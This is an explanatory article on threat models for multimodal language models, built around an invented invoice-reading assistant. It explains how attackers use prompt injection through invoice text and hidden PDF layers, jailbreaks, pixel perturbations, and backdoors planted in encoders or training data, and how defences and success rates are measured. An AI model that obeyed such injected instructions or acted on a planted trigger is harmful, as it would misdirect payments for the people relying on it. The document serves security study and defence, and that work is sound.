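# Threat models for multimodal language models: what attackers can access, and which attacks an input-side defence can cover

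## How a multimodal model takes in data, and what a threat model states

A multimodal language model takes images, audio, video or files as well as text. Businesses use such models to read scanned documents, answer questions about photographs and operate software from screenshots. Each added kind of input gives an attacker another way to influence what the model does, and a large research literature covers these attacks and the defences against them. To understand a result from this research, a reader needs to know what kind of attacker the researchers assumed. A threat model describes that attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and budget, and defines what counts as a successful attack.

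We use one invented example throughout. A company gives its accounts staff an assistant built on a multimodal model. Staff type requests to the assistant, which reads supplier invoices as images and PDFs, looks up web pages (for example, to check a supplier's address), and can start payments.

### From file to answer

Suppose a supplier sends a photographed invoice as a JPEG. Ordinary software, outside the model, decodes the compressed file into a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers from 0 to 255 for the brightness of red, green and blue. The software then resizes the grid to dimensions the model accepts. Alibaba's Qwen models at first used one fixed input size. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), that changed with Qwen2-VL, which resizes the whole image but produces more tokens for a larger one. (A token is the unit in which a language model processes its input; in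 text it is a word or part of one.)

The encoder, a neural network, then divides the image into small square patches and computes a feature vector (a list of numbers representing what the patch shows) for each one. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical encoder, which has about 400 million parameters and feeds language models of up to 235 billion.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own word vectors have a different length and encode information differently. A connector converts the image vectors into the form the language model uses. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of feature vectors into a single visual token. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models read long texts presented as images, reports that an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels form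 a 56 × 56 grid of 3,136 patches, and merging them in groups of four leaves 784 tokens. Each visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels, enough for a few letters of small print on an invoice.

In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors then enter the language model's context like any other token vectors, and the model attends to image and text together as it generates its answer.

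Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the whole chain in one line:

y = L(C(E(x)), q)

The input x is the decoded, resized image. The encoder E turns x into a set of feature vectors, E(x), and the connector C turns those into a set of visual tokens, C(E(x)). The language model L takes the visual tokens and the text prompt q and produces the answer y. For the invoice assistant, q contains both the clerk's request and the company's standing instructions.

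L receives the image and the prompt as one sequence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, traces many security flaws in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. For example, a sentence printed at the foot of an invoice reaches L by the same route as the amount due, and nothing in the formula marks it as data rather than an instruction.

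The formula is a simplification. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels inside the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. Connectors also differ between models. BLIP-2 uses a small network with learned queries that select and compress the encoder's output. Flamingo builds its connector into the language model as extra attention layers, so C and L are not cleanly separate.

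Audio follows the same chain but has its own encoder, which takes a waveform as input. Video arrives as a series of frames, and Qwen3-VL puts a text timestamp before each group of frames. For a PDF, software may extract the text and add it to the prompt, or render the pages as images and send them through E.

Some newer models have no connector. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss open model that turns images and audio into discrete codes before the language model runs, so no image or audio encoder is part of the language model's own computation. Its vocabulary has 131,072 text entries, to which the developers added 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes. A change to the pixels affects the language model only if it changes at least one code, whereas a connector can pass on a tiny change as a slightly different vector. Google's Gemma 4 12B also avoids a separate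 encoder, but does so by projecting raw image patches directly into the language model's space.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described encoder-based designs as still dominant for image understanding in May 2026, although *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) describes the field as moving beyond the attached encoder. The comparison by An, Lu and colleagues includes only models with a published architecture, so it doesn't show how common encoder-based designs are among closed commercial models. With that reservation, the formula remains the best single description.

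### The parts of a threat model

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that a threat model state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without these, they argue, a claim of security is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights, and no filter on images would help.

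An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from black-box access (inputs and outputs only) through gray-box to white-box access (the weights). Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' abilities into sending queries, changing documents or web pages the model will read, tampering with training data, and modifying the model. An attacker may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who can edit a web page may have no account on the system that reads it.

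A threat model should also separately state the attacker's budget and the success criterion, which studies often leave vague. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists both the permitted change to the input and the computing effort among the things to specify. For a live system, the budget should also include the number of attempts. The success criterion is the rule that decides whether an attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put it first in their formal definition, before the range of requests the attacker cares about and the conditions under which the attacker works.

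### Four goals

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) sorts attacks into four families by the attacker's goal, and these families apply well to the invoice assistant.

- **Wrong answers.** The attacker wants a false output to an innocent request. A subtly altered scan leads the assistant to report a total of 7,900 where the page shows 1,900.
- **Jailbreaks.** A user gets the model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, mark the difference from the first goal neatly: the output is unauthorized rather than misleading. It may be perfectly accurate.
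- **Prompt injection.** The attacker places instructions in data the model reads, so that it serves the attacker and not the user. An invoice carries text that redirects a payment. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use the bare term more widely, so that it takes in jailbreaks as well.)
- **Planted behaviour.** Before the company ever uses the model, someone builds in a backdoor, a response that appears only under chosen conditions. The assistant works normally until an invoice bears a certain mark, and then approves it.

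Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterize in full, 20 cover attacks that cause wrong answers, 21 jailbreaks, 14 injection and 11 planted behaviour, with one work counted twice. They acknowledge that these families of attack overlap in practice. For example, an altered image may be used to produce a jailbreak.

Unlike the other three headings, planted behaviour describes when and where the attacker acts more than what they want, since a backdoor, once triggered, produces a wrong answer, a forbidden one or a hijacked action. It has its own heading because the attacker has changed E, C or L, while a defence that examines x checks a different part of the chain. The four headings also leave out some aims on the NIST list, such as making a system unavailable or extracting private data. An injected instruction can serve either aim.

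### Perturbation limits

Many image attacks add a small change, δ, to every pixel, and researchers state the limit on its size as a fraction such as 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Programs usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value of a pixel change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Researchers write this limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change to any single colour value.

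The limit applies to each colour value separately, so the attacker can change every value in the image by up to that amount. An image of 896 × 896 pixels has about 2.4 million colour values, which gives the attacker an enormous number of combinations to search, even though most people would not notice the changes.

Such limits make experiments precise, but Carlini and colleagues concede that they match real threats poorly. A model that fails under a small limit will almost certainly fail against freer attackers too, but passing that test doesn't show that it can resist an attacker who ignores the limit. Our supplier is such an attacker, who composes the entire invoice and is restrained only by the risk that a clerk will look at the page. Carlini and colleagues also point out that people often assume, without saying so, that the attacker sets the model's input values directly. Our supplier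 controls the file, which the company's software decodes and resizes before anything reaches E.

### Attack success rate, and when two rates compare

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked cases, that meet the study's definition of success, so it depends heavily on that definition.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and an older one, GCG, scored 31%. The two figures measure different things, because the new method drew 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the highest-scoring one passed, while GCG got one response. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The researchers also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller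 Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of that model reported 88% for its best dedicated jailbreak, under a similar though not identical judge.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is tα + f(1 − α). Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%. If the judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the first system, the expected measured rate is 60%. If it has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the second, the expected measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but the difference in its error rates accounts for the entire 14-point gap.

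*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of such effects on real outputs. The study ran GCG against two text-only Llama models and scored the same 1,040 responses with eight commonly used automated evaluators. The reported attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator gave a higher rate for Llama-2 (4.4%) than for Llama-3 (1.9%), while another gave a higher rate for Llama-3 (7.7%) than for Llama-2 (3.5%). A human annotator found hardly any difference between the models. The evaluators disagreed partly because of errors, such as flagging refusals that mentioned bombs, and partly because they defined harm differently. Some count any answer that does not refuse, while others count only output that could plausibly hurt someone. The study also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 23 gave no definition of harm and only five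 developed their own.

Some comparisons are still useful. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the model's internals to remove its tendency to refuse, and all eight evaluators scored it 58 to 91 points above GCG. Large gaps within one study, on the same outputs, tend to remain when the evaluator changes, but small gaps may not. Gaps between studies with different criteria mean very little. Wang and colleagues report success of up to 99.9% for a backdoor planted in a connector, where success means that the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Comparing that figure with a 5% jailbreak rate doesn't show that backdoors are twenty times as dangerous. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots, similarly notes that the success of a targeted backdoor and the loss of performance under an adversarial patch measure different risks.

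### Two threat models for one assistant

The invoice assistant needs at least two threat models, since the people who might abuse it stand in quite different places.

| | Dishonest user | Dishonest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A jailbreak: have the assistant forge documents for a false expense claim, which its developer trained it to refuse | Prompt injection or a wrong answer: have the company pay too much, or pay the wrong account |
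| Knowledge | Sees every answer and refusal; may know which model the company uses | May know only that software reads the invoices; sees little beyond whether money arrives |
| Ability | Writes the request and attaches any file | Writes the invoice and the supplier's own web pages; cannot write the request |
| Budget | Dozens of tries, until someone checks the logs | An invoice or so a month, each of which must look normal to a clerk |
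| Success criterion | A usable forged document within 50 tries | A payment starts that no employee asked for, counted per invoice |

In the first threat model, the user is the attacker and controls both x and q. In the second, the supplier controls x and perhaps some web text, and the user is the victim. A defence that trusts the typed request and examines only attached files suits the second threat model, but in the first it misses attacks made through the typed request.

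Each attacker's budget of attempts matters just as much. Suppose every attempt by either attacker has an independent 5% chance of success. An employee with 50 attempts then has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and a supplier who sends twelve invoices a year has about a 46% chance. A defence that cuts the success rate to 1% per attempt lowers the supplier's chance to 11%, which a company might accept if clerks also check the larger payments, but the employee's chance is still about 40%.

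## What black-box, gray-box and white-box access mean

The employee and the supplier differ in what they know about the model as well as in how often they can try. Researchers usually sort attackers' knowledge into three levels. The formula y = L(C(E(x)), q) defines two of these levels precisely and the third only loosely.

An attacker with black-box access can only choose the inputs x or q, or both, and read the output y. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers in E, C and L learned during training) and can use them to compute gradients. Gray-box access falls between these two. The attacker knows or holds part of the system, such as the encoder E, or sees the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token.

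A gradient is a list with one number for each input value. Each number gives the effect of a tiny change in that value on something the attacker cares about, such as the probability that the assistant reports 7,900 where the page shows 1,900. An attacker who has the weights can get the whole list from one calculation that runs backwards through the network. An attacker without them can estimate each number by changing one colour value slightly, resending the image and comparing the outputs. Estimating the whole gradient once this way takes about 2.4 million queries for an image of 896 × 896 pixels, one for each colour value. The output also has to include something finer than text, because such a small change rarely alters a printed answer.

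Better methods need far fewer queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. Other attackers compute gradients on their own surrogate model and rely on the resulting attack also working on the target. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box attacks.

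Access to the weights helps an attacker most with images. The attacker can use gradients to adjust every pixel slightly, but can't adjust words this way because text is made of discrete tokens. *Unbridled Icarus* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of image attacks, cites a white-box jailbreak study by Qi and colleagues in which optimising an image was about 12 times faster than optimising text.

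### Where gray-box begins and ends

Published definitions of the middle level share the idea of partial access and not much else.

| Source | What a gray-box attacker has |
|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Gradients of the model's pretrained encoder, or a surrogate with similar structure and function |
| Jain and colleagues | Certain components, such as the vision encoder, or knowledge of the training data; the full language model stays unknown |
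| Li and colleagues | Training data, the architecture without its weights, or logits (the raw scores behind output probabilities) |
| Vassilev and colleagues | The architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data |
| Casper and colleagues | Limited internal information, such as input embeddings, neuron activations or output probabilities |

Surveys can classify the same attack differently because they define the access levels differently. In 2023, Dong and colleagues optimised images on encoders they held, then used the images against Google's Bard chatbot. Jain and colleagues describe this as a successful black-box attack, since the attackers could only query Bard. Fan and colleagues classify it as gray-box because the attackers had gradients from similar models.

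Counts of attacks by access level also depend on how each survey defines the levels. Fan and colleagues classify 6 of 23 attacks as gray-box. Jain and colleagues classify only 4 of 65 works as gray-box, with 36 black-box, 16 white-box and 9 that span several levels. The two surveys cover different papers, which explains some of the gap, but a reader can't tell how much. A statement such as "most published attacks are black-box" therefore needs a definition of black-box.

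Definitions of white-box access also differ. Vassilev and colleagues define it as full knowledge of the system, including the training data and any defences in place. Casper and colleagues define it as access to weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). They classify access to training data, documentation and source code separately, as outside-the-box access.

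### One attack under all three labels

Shadowcast is a poisoning attack that plants doctored image–text pairs in a model's training data. In a table of representative attacks, Jain and colleagues list it under white-box, gray-box and black-box access, and they give a different reason for each. The white-box attacker exploits access to the data or the fine-tuning pipeline. The gray-box attacker has limited control over data sources or pretrained components. The black-box attacker doesn't know which model will be deployed and relies on the poison working across different training pipelines.

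All of this could be true of one person. Someone who uploads pictures to a site that dataset builders copy has some control over a data source but doesn't know which model will be trained on it. The first two reasons concern what the attacker can change and the last concerns what the attacker knows, so the labels don't rank Shadowcast's attackers by strength, though they seem to.

The three levels suit attacks on a finished model, where having the weights settles whether the attacker can compute gradients. They fit poisoning less well, because the final weights don't exist yet when the poisoner acts. A poisoner benefits instead from knowing the starting model and the training recipe, and from controlling a share of the data. Fan and colleagues label all three poisoning attacks in their comparison black-box, meaning that the attacker has no inside information and constructs the bad data from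 experience. The labels are consistent, but they don't show how much data each attacker has to control.

Jain and colleagues also list an attack by Zhao and colleagues under both gray-box and black-box, but this double listing makes sense because the work has two parts. According to Fan and colleagues, one part uses gradients from a public encoder, and the other refines the image through repeated queries.

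### Knowledge, ability and budget

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues avoid much of this confusion by classifying what an attacker knows separately from what the attacker can do. They apply the three labels only to knowledge. They add that read-only access may still matter, because an attacker who can read the weights or training data can mount stronger attacks.

Suppose the invoice company runs a model whose weights anyone can download, and the supplier finds out which one. The supplier now has white-box knowledge of the model, but the same ability and budget as before. They still can't change the clerk's request or send more than about one invoice a month. The employee may know nothing about the model's internals, but writes the request, reads every answer and can try 50 times. For a jailbreak, the employee is clearly the stronger attacker because the supplier never sees what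 the model writes, but ranking the two by these labels alone would put the supplier first.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes seven attackers by access and knowledge instead of using the three levels as its main scheme. Two of them work through queries and differ largely in their query budget: an ordinary user who types prompts, and an attacker who submits many queries and adapts to the responses. A third controls web pages, PDFs or emails that the system may later read. The other four influence training data, supply fine-tuning data or model updates, tamper with software and model files, or work inside the organisation with access to its logs, prompts and settings. An insider who can rewrite the assistant's standing instructions does not need gradients or repeated attempts.

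Hashemi Natanzi and Tang don't treat the seven categories as mutually exclusive. A black-box user might plant text on a public page, wait for the system to retrieve it, and use the result to gain further access. A threat model that puts this attacker in a single category at the start will be wrong once their access changes.

### How much "black-box" leaves open

Attackers who only query a model can still differ greatly. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) specifies such an attacker as a triple (Q, D, P). Q is the query budget, the total number of calls to the model. D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts available to the attacker. P is the interface profile, which describes what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the answer, and what comes back.

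An interface may accept only a prompt, or it may also accept a system prompt, earlier turns of conversation, settings such as randomness, or a prefill, which is text that the model must use as the start of its answer. The provider may then filter or shorten the answer, or summarise the model's reasoning. The interface may return only text, or it may also return token probabilities and records of tool use.

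Providers change what access they offer over time. Anthropic's earlier Claude models accepted prefills, but its models from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards do not. DeepSeek still offers the feature. Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities, which were once widely available. A black-box result from a few years ago may therefore depend on a feature that the same company no longer provides.

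The researchers built the framework for distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model on the answers of another company's "teacher" model, and tested it only on text models. Their test case was antidistillation sampling, a defence that skews the teacher's choice of tokens so that a student learns less from its answers. Its inventors had assumed an attacker who asks each of 5,231 maths problems once, so that Q = D. Under that assumption, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by 20%.

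Libon and colleagues kept the same problems and made the attacker slightly stronger. Deleting repetitive passages from the collected answers, which takes no extra queries, already recovered much of the lost accuracy. Doubling the budget to 10,462 calls almost removed the defence's effect at the three weakest of its five tested strengths. Adding a prefill of a single word gained about 5 percentage points more at every budget, and with enough queries it brought the student close to full recovery at all five strengths. Every one of these attackers has black-box access in the usual sense. (D stayed fixed throughout, so the experiments give no evidence about the data budget.)

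For attacks on multimodal models, the interface profile would have to include which file types the service accepts, how large an image may be, and whether the service compresses or resizes it. The data budget matters more for the supplier than for an employee seeking a jailbreak, because each invoice must correspond to a plausible delivery, while the employee can write new requests freely.

Query budgets apply more directly. A supplier who sends twelve invoices a year would need 83 years to make 1,000 queries, the upper end of what Vassilev and colleagues call typical for attacks on classifiers, and would learn almost nothing from each attempt. However, Libon and colleagues don't count the attacker's own computing against the budget, because the provider can't limit it. A supplier who prepares the image on a surrogate model does nearly all the work on their own computers and may send only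 one invoice, so a low query limit does little to stop them.

### Attackers' access and auditors' access

Some definitions come from work on audits, where outside experts test an AI system for its developer, a regulator or the public. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, partly because such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough. These claims are compatible, since the minimum for an informative audit may be less than a rigorous audit needs.

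Black-box attackers can still be effective, because they need only one input that works. Casper and colleagues explain that queries can prove that a failure exists, by producing an input that causes it, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. Black-box access is therefore more limiting for an auditor who wants to rule failures out.

The audit scheme also counts the ability to fine-tune as part of white-box access, whereas the NIST taxonomy keeps the two separate. Combining them makes sense for auditors because a developer can grant them both at once, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, while attackers gain access bit by bit.

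### Five hard cases

*A closed model with a public encoder.* Suppose a provider keeps L and C secret but builds on a published E. An attacker can compute how each pixel affects the encoder's feature vectors, and so can alter an image of an invoice to move its vectors towards those of a different image. They can't compute how the language model will respond. Both Fan and colleagues and Jain and colleagues call this gray-box, and it is the clearest example of that level. The label depends on whether the provider has retrained the encoder, which the attacker may be unable to check. If it has, the attacker has only an approximation of the encoder, and the attack becomes a transfer attack.

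Casper and colleagues and Li and colleagues classify an interface that returns token probabilities as gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues count attacks that use a classifier's confidence scores as black-box, and call them score-based to distinguish them from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. For generative models, they treat token probabilities as a richer form of query access. Gray-box is the better label, because the probabilities expose something from inside the model that the text alone does not. Whichever label is used, access to the probabilities makes a large practical difference. A small change to the image might raise the probability of "7" from 0.012 to 0.013 while the total in the model's output stays at 1,900, and an attacker who sees that increase knows how to change the image next.

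With a *fine-tuning service*, a customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model on them, keeping the weights on its own machines. The customer can change the model but can't inspect its weights. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning beyond both black-box and gray-box access. They use the term "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets auditors run any white-box procedure without copying the weights, but a service that only fine-tunes offers much less. Li and colleagues classify jailbreaks through small-scale retraining as gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues list public fine-tuning interfaces under model control, an ability that doesn't depend on what the attacker knows about the model. Their description is the most accurate, because the customer has only black-box knowledge but has the unusually powerful ability to change the model.

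When a service runs an open-weight model behind a query interface, an attacker who knows which model it is can download the same weights and compute gradients. The attacker then has white-box access to E, C and L, because the label depends on what the attacker knows rather than on how the service delivers the model. Access is still black-box for the parts the company added, such as its standing instructions, filters and image-resizing software. If the company has fine-tuned the model, the downloaded copy is only a close surrogate. The attacker can also retrain that copy, but doing so doesn't change the deployed model. On a strict reading of the NIST definitions, an attacker who has the weights but not the training data has gray-box access. Developers often release weights and keep the data private, so that reading would relabel many attacks that the field usually calls white-box.

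The literature disagrees most about how to classify attacks prepared on a surrogate model. Fan and colleagues call them gray-box, Jain and colleagues treat transfer as a standard black-box method, and Casper and colleagues list it among the techniques that need only queries. Vassilev and colleagues use both labels, describing transfer as a black-box way to fool classifiers and as the most popular gray-box way to degrade a model by poisoning. It helps to state the attacker's access to each model separately. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate and, usually, black-box access to the target. If they chose the surrogate because it shares an encoder with the target, they know part of the target, so the attack is gray-box.

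### The defender's access

Defenders also differ in what they can see and change, and their level of access may not match the attacker's. A model's developer has its weights. A company that rents a closed model through an API has little more access than its own customers, but it can write the system prompt and alter inputs before they reach the model.

*DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers both white-box and black-box defenders. Its defence shrinks each image slightly, surrounds it with a border of trained pixels, and adds a written safety instruction to the prompt, all meant to make the model refuse malicious requests. This is an input-side defence because the model's weights never change, but training the border requires gradients. A white-box defender trains the border on the model it will protect. A black-box defender trains it on a surrogate model and hopes it transfers,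 just as a black-box attacker would. The assumed attacker is black-box in both cases.

The researchers tested the defence on FigStep, a set of 500 image–text pairs that hide harmful requests as text in the image. The figures below are the percentages of requests each model resisted, as judged by another language model. The surrogate was LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Protected model | No defence | Written instruction only | Instruction and border from the surrogate | Instruction and border trained on this model |
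|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 43.0 | 44.2 | – | 84.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.6 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 58.0 | 67.4 | 70.4 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.8 | 99.4 | 100.0 | – |

For the black-box defender, the written instruction provided most of the protection, and the transferred border added between 0.6 and 3 points. On two of the three models, the instruction left little room for improvement. DeepSeek-VL is a better test of the border, because a third of the requests still got through with the instruction alone, and the border stopped few of them. For the white-box defender, the border added 40 points on LLaVA-1.5-13B but only 2.4 on Qwen2-VL, so the evidence for a large white-box advantage comes from one model. The border also lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on MME, a test of ordinary image understanding, from 1,818 to 1,602.

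Zhang and colleagues exclude white-box attackers from their threat model because, they argue, such attacks rarely apply to services reached through an interface. They did run one stress test with images optimised by a gradient method. LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 93% of 100 requests with the trained border and 81% with a border of random pixels. That reason for excluding white-box attackers holds for closed models, but anyone can download the weights of all four models in the table, so a service that runs one of them may face a white-box attacker.

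## Where an attacker can reach a multimodal system

The employee and the supplier both attack through the assistant's everyday requests and documents. Other people can reach the assistant too, some of them years before the company buys it. NIST's security glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as every place on its boundary where an attacker could get in, disturb the system or take data out, so it includes outputs as well as inputs. The table follows a system from training to output. The access column gives what an attacker at each stage typically knows about the model, and any unusual power they have there.

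| Entry point | Who can reach it | Access level | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose pages or pictures dataset builders copy | Usually black-box, since a poisoner rarely knows which model will learn from the data | A stranger, perhaps years earlier |
| Third-party components | Publishers of encoders, add-on weights or code, and anyone who tampers with their releases | White-box for the component, gray-box for the finished system | The publisher of the image encoder |
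| Fine-tuning service | The customer, and anyone who supplies the customer's examples | Black-box, plus the power to change the model | The supplier, if the company trains on old invoices |
| Stored weights | Staff or intruders who can replace the files | White-box, plus the power to change the model | The firm that hosts the model |
| Typed text | Users | Black-box for a closed model, white-box if the weights are public | The employee |
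| Images and files | Users, and whoever made the image or file | As for typed text | The employee and the supplier |
| Audio and video | Users, and whoever made the recording | As for typed text | Nobody, because the assistant takes neither |
| Web pages and search results | Anyone who can publish or edit a page the system may read | Usually black-box, often without seeing the answer | The supplier, through their own website |
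| Tool outputs | Whoever runs the tool or writes the data it returns | Usually black-box | The payment provider, whose confirmations the assistant reads |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose content the system saves for later | Usually black-box | Nobody, unless the company lets the assistant keep notes on suppliers |
| Generation settings | The operator, and customers of a programming interface | Black-box | The company's developers, but not its clerks |
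| Serving software | Operators, insiders and intruders | Control of the machine, with or without knowledge of the model | The company's IT staff and the hosting firm |
| Outputs | Anyone who reads them or controls where they go | Black-box | The employee, who reads answers, and the supplier, who receives payments |

### Before the model is in use

The company probably made none of the assistant's main parts. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application (Vassilev et al., NIST, 2025). Developers scrape much of the data from public websites, where outsiders can plant examples.

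A model download may contain more than the model's weights. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn about adapters, small sets of extra weights that can change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay intact. They also mention tokenizers, which split text into tokens, and repositories whose code runs when the model loads. An attacker who controls that code doesn't need to know anything about the model.

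Multimodal systems add the encoder to this list, and developers reuse the same encoders in many models. In the BadVision attack, Liu and Zhang poisoned an encoder so that it gave images carrying a trigger the feature vectors of content the attacker had chosen. Jain and colleagues stress that the backdoor then spreads to the models built on that encoder, even though the attacker changes only E in the formula y = L(C(E(x)), q) and never touches the language model.

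### While the model is in use

An uploaded image can carry two different attacks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots, separates them by what goes wrong first. If someone puts an instruction on a sign, the robot may read it correctly but mistakenly treat it as a command, whereas if someone alters the pixels, the robot's observation is already false. Our supplier can do either with one JPEG, by printing a sentence at the foot of the invoice or by altering pixels until 1,900 reads as 7,900. Better perception would help only against the altered pixels. To defend against the printed sentence, the company has to limit what text in an invoice may authorise.

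The text that software extracts from a PDF can also differ from the page a clerk sees. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, describes fonts whose displayed letters don't match the characters stored in the file. Web pages have a similar weakness, since browsers don't display HTML comments but a program reading the raw text still receives them. Whether the supplier can use such a trick in a PDF depends on how the company's software reads the file. If it renders each page as an image, an invisible text layer never reaches the model, though print too faint for a clerk to notice still might.

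Researchers have studied sound and video much less than images. Of the 65 works that the survey by Jain and colleagues characterises in full, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio and only 4 specifically target video. The audio studies that the survey cites report high success rates for spoken harmful requests, and varying the language or accent raised those rates substantially, so the small number of studies doesn't mean that audio is safer. In video, attackers have spread malicious cues over many frames to get past defences that work on single images.

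Web pages and tool outputs matter most for agents, which work in steps and feed the output of each step into the next. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* that hundreds of companies had adopted MCP, a protocol that Anthropic proposed in 2024 to connect agents with outside tools and data. An agent connected this way may read text from many operators during one task.

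An injected instruction often stops working once the document that carried it is gone. An instruction saved in memory can last longer, because the system may repeatedly retrieve the poisoned entry and treat it as experience. Liu and colleagues add that automatic summaries can entrench such an entry. Only 2 of the 58 attack records in their survey cover memory and other stored context, compared with 29 for perception. They caution that these counts measure research attention, not danger.

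Control over generation settings, such as randomness, usually only changes an attacker's odds of success. Control over the serving software is far more serious, because it lets an attacker swap the weights, rewrite the system prompt or change an answer after the model has produced it.

A model's output can do harm even when nobody reads it. NIST warns about applications that turn a model's text into commands and run them without human supervision, and the invoice assistant comes close to this when it starts a payment. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, points out that the protocol's cryptographic mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that led to it. Even with a secure payment step, a deceived assistant could issue a valid payment to the wrong account.

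Attackers can also query a model and use its outputs to recover training examples, or to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a review of 229 works on multimodal models, describes both attacks.

### How surveys sort attacks

Most surveys don't sort attacks by entry point. Jain and colleagues sort them by the attacker's goal. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort them by eight life-cycle stages and list attackers separately. Sun and colleagues sort them by the information flow an attack disturbs. Three of these flows belong to the model: prediction, learning and inference (the extraction of private data). The other three belong to the surrounding system and cover an agent's actions, its interactions with other agents and its memory.

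Li and colleagues sort threats by how modalities such as text, images and audio interact. In compromised integration, one manipulated input corrupts the combined result. In misalignment, an image's features no longer match its meaning, or match the wrong meaning. In fused risk, inputs that are harmless on their own cause harm when combined.

Here is where four attacks on the invoice assistant fall under each scheme.

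| Attack | By goal | By stage and attacker | By information flow | By interaction of modalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier hides an instruction in an invoice image | Control and injection | Retrieval or prompting; external-content attacker | Action | Compromised integration |
| Supplier alters pixels to change the total | Integrity | Prompting; external-content attacker | Prediction | Compromised integration or misalignment |
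| Employee uploads a forbidden request written as an image | Safety and jailbreak | Prompting; ordinary user | Prediction | Compromised integration or fused risk |
| Publisher plants a backdoor in the encoder | Poisoning and backdoor | Supply chain; supply-chain attacker | Learning | Compromised integration |

Sorting by goal gives each attack its own heading, which helps a company work out what it could lose. But the headings don't show someone deciding where to put a check that three of the four attacks arrive as an uploaded image. Jain and colleagues still had a good reason for their choice, because the same kind of attack often works in several modalities, and sorting by modality would scatter related attacks.

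The life-cycle scheme separates the employee from the supplier, and the uploads from the tampered encoder. It also clarifies loose terms such as "poisoning", which can refer to training data, retrieval documents, a tool's description or stored memory. Different people have access to each of these. The scheme is less useful for comparing modalities, because typed text, images and audio all belong to the prompting stage.

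Sun and colleagues object that sorting by outcome doesn't identify the underlying vulnerability. They build their own scheme on the Shannon–Hartley formula for the capacity of a communication channel:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

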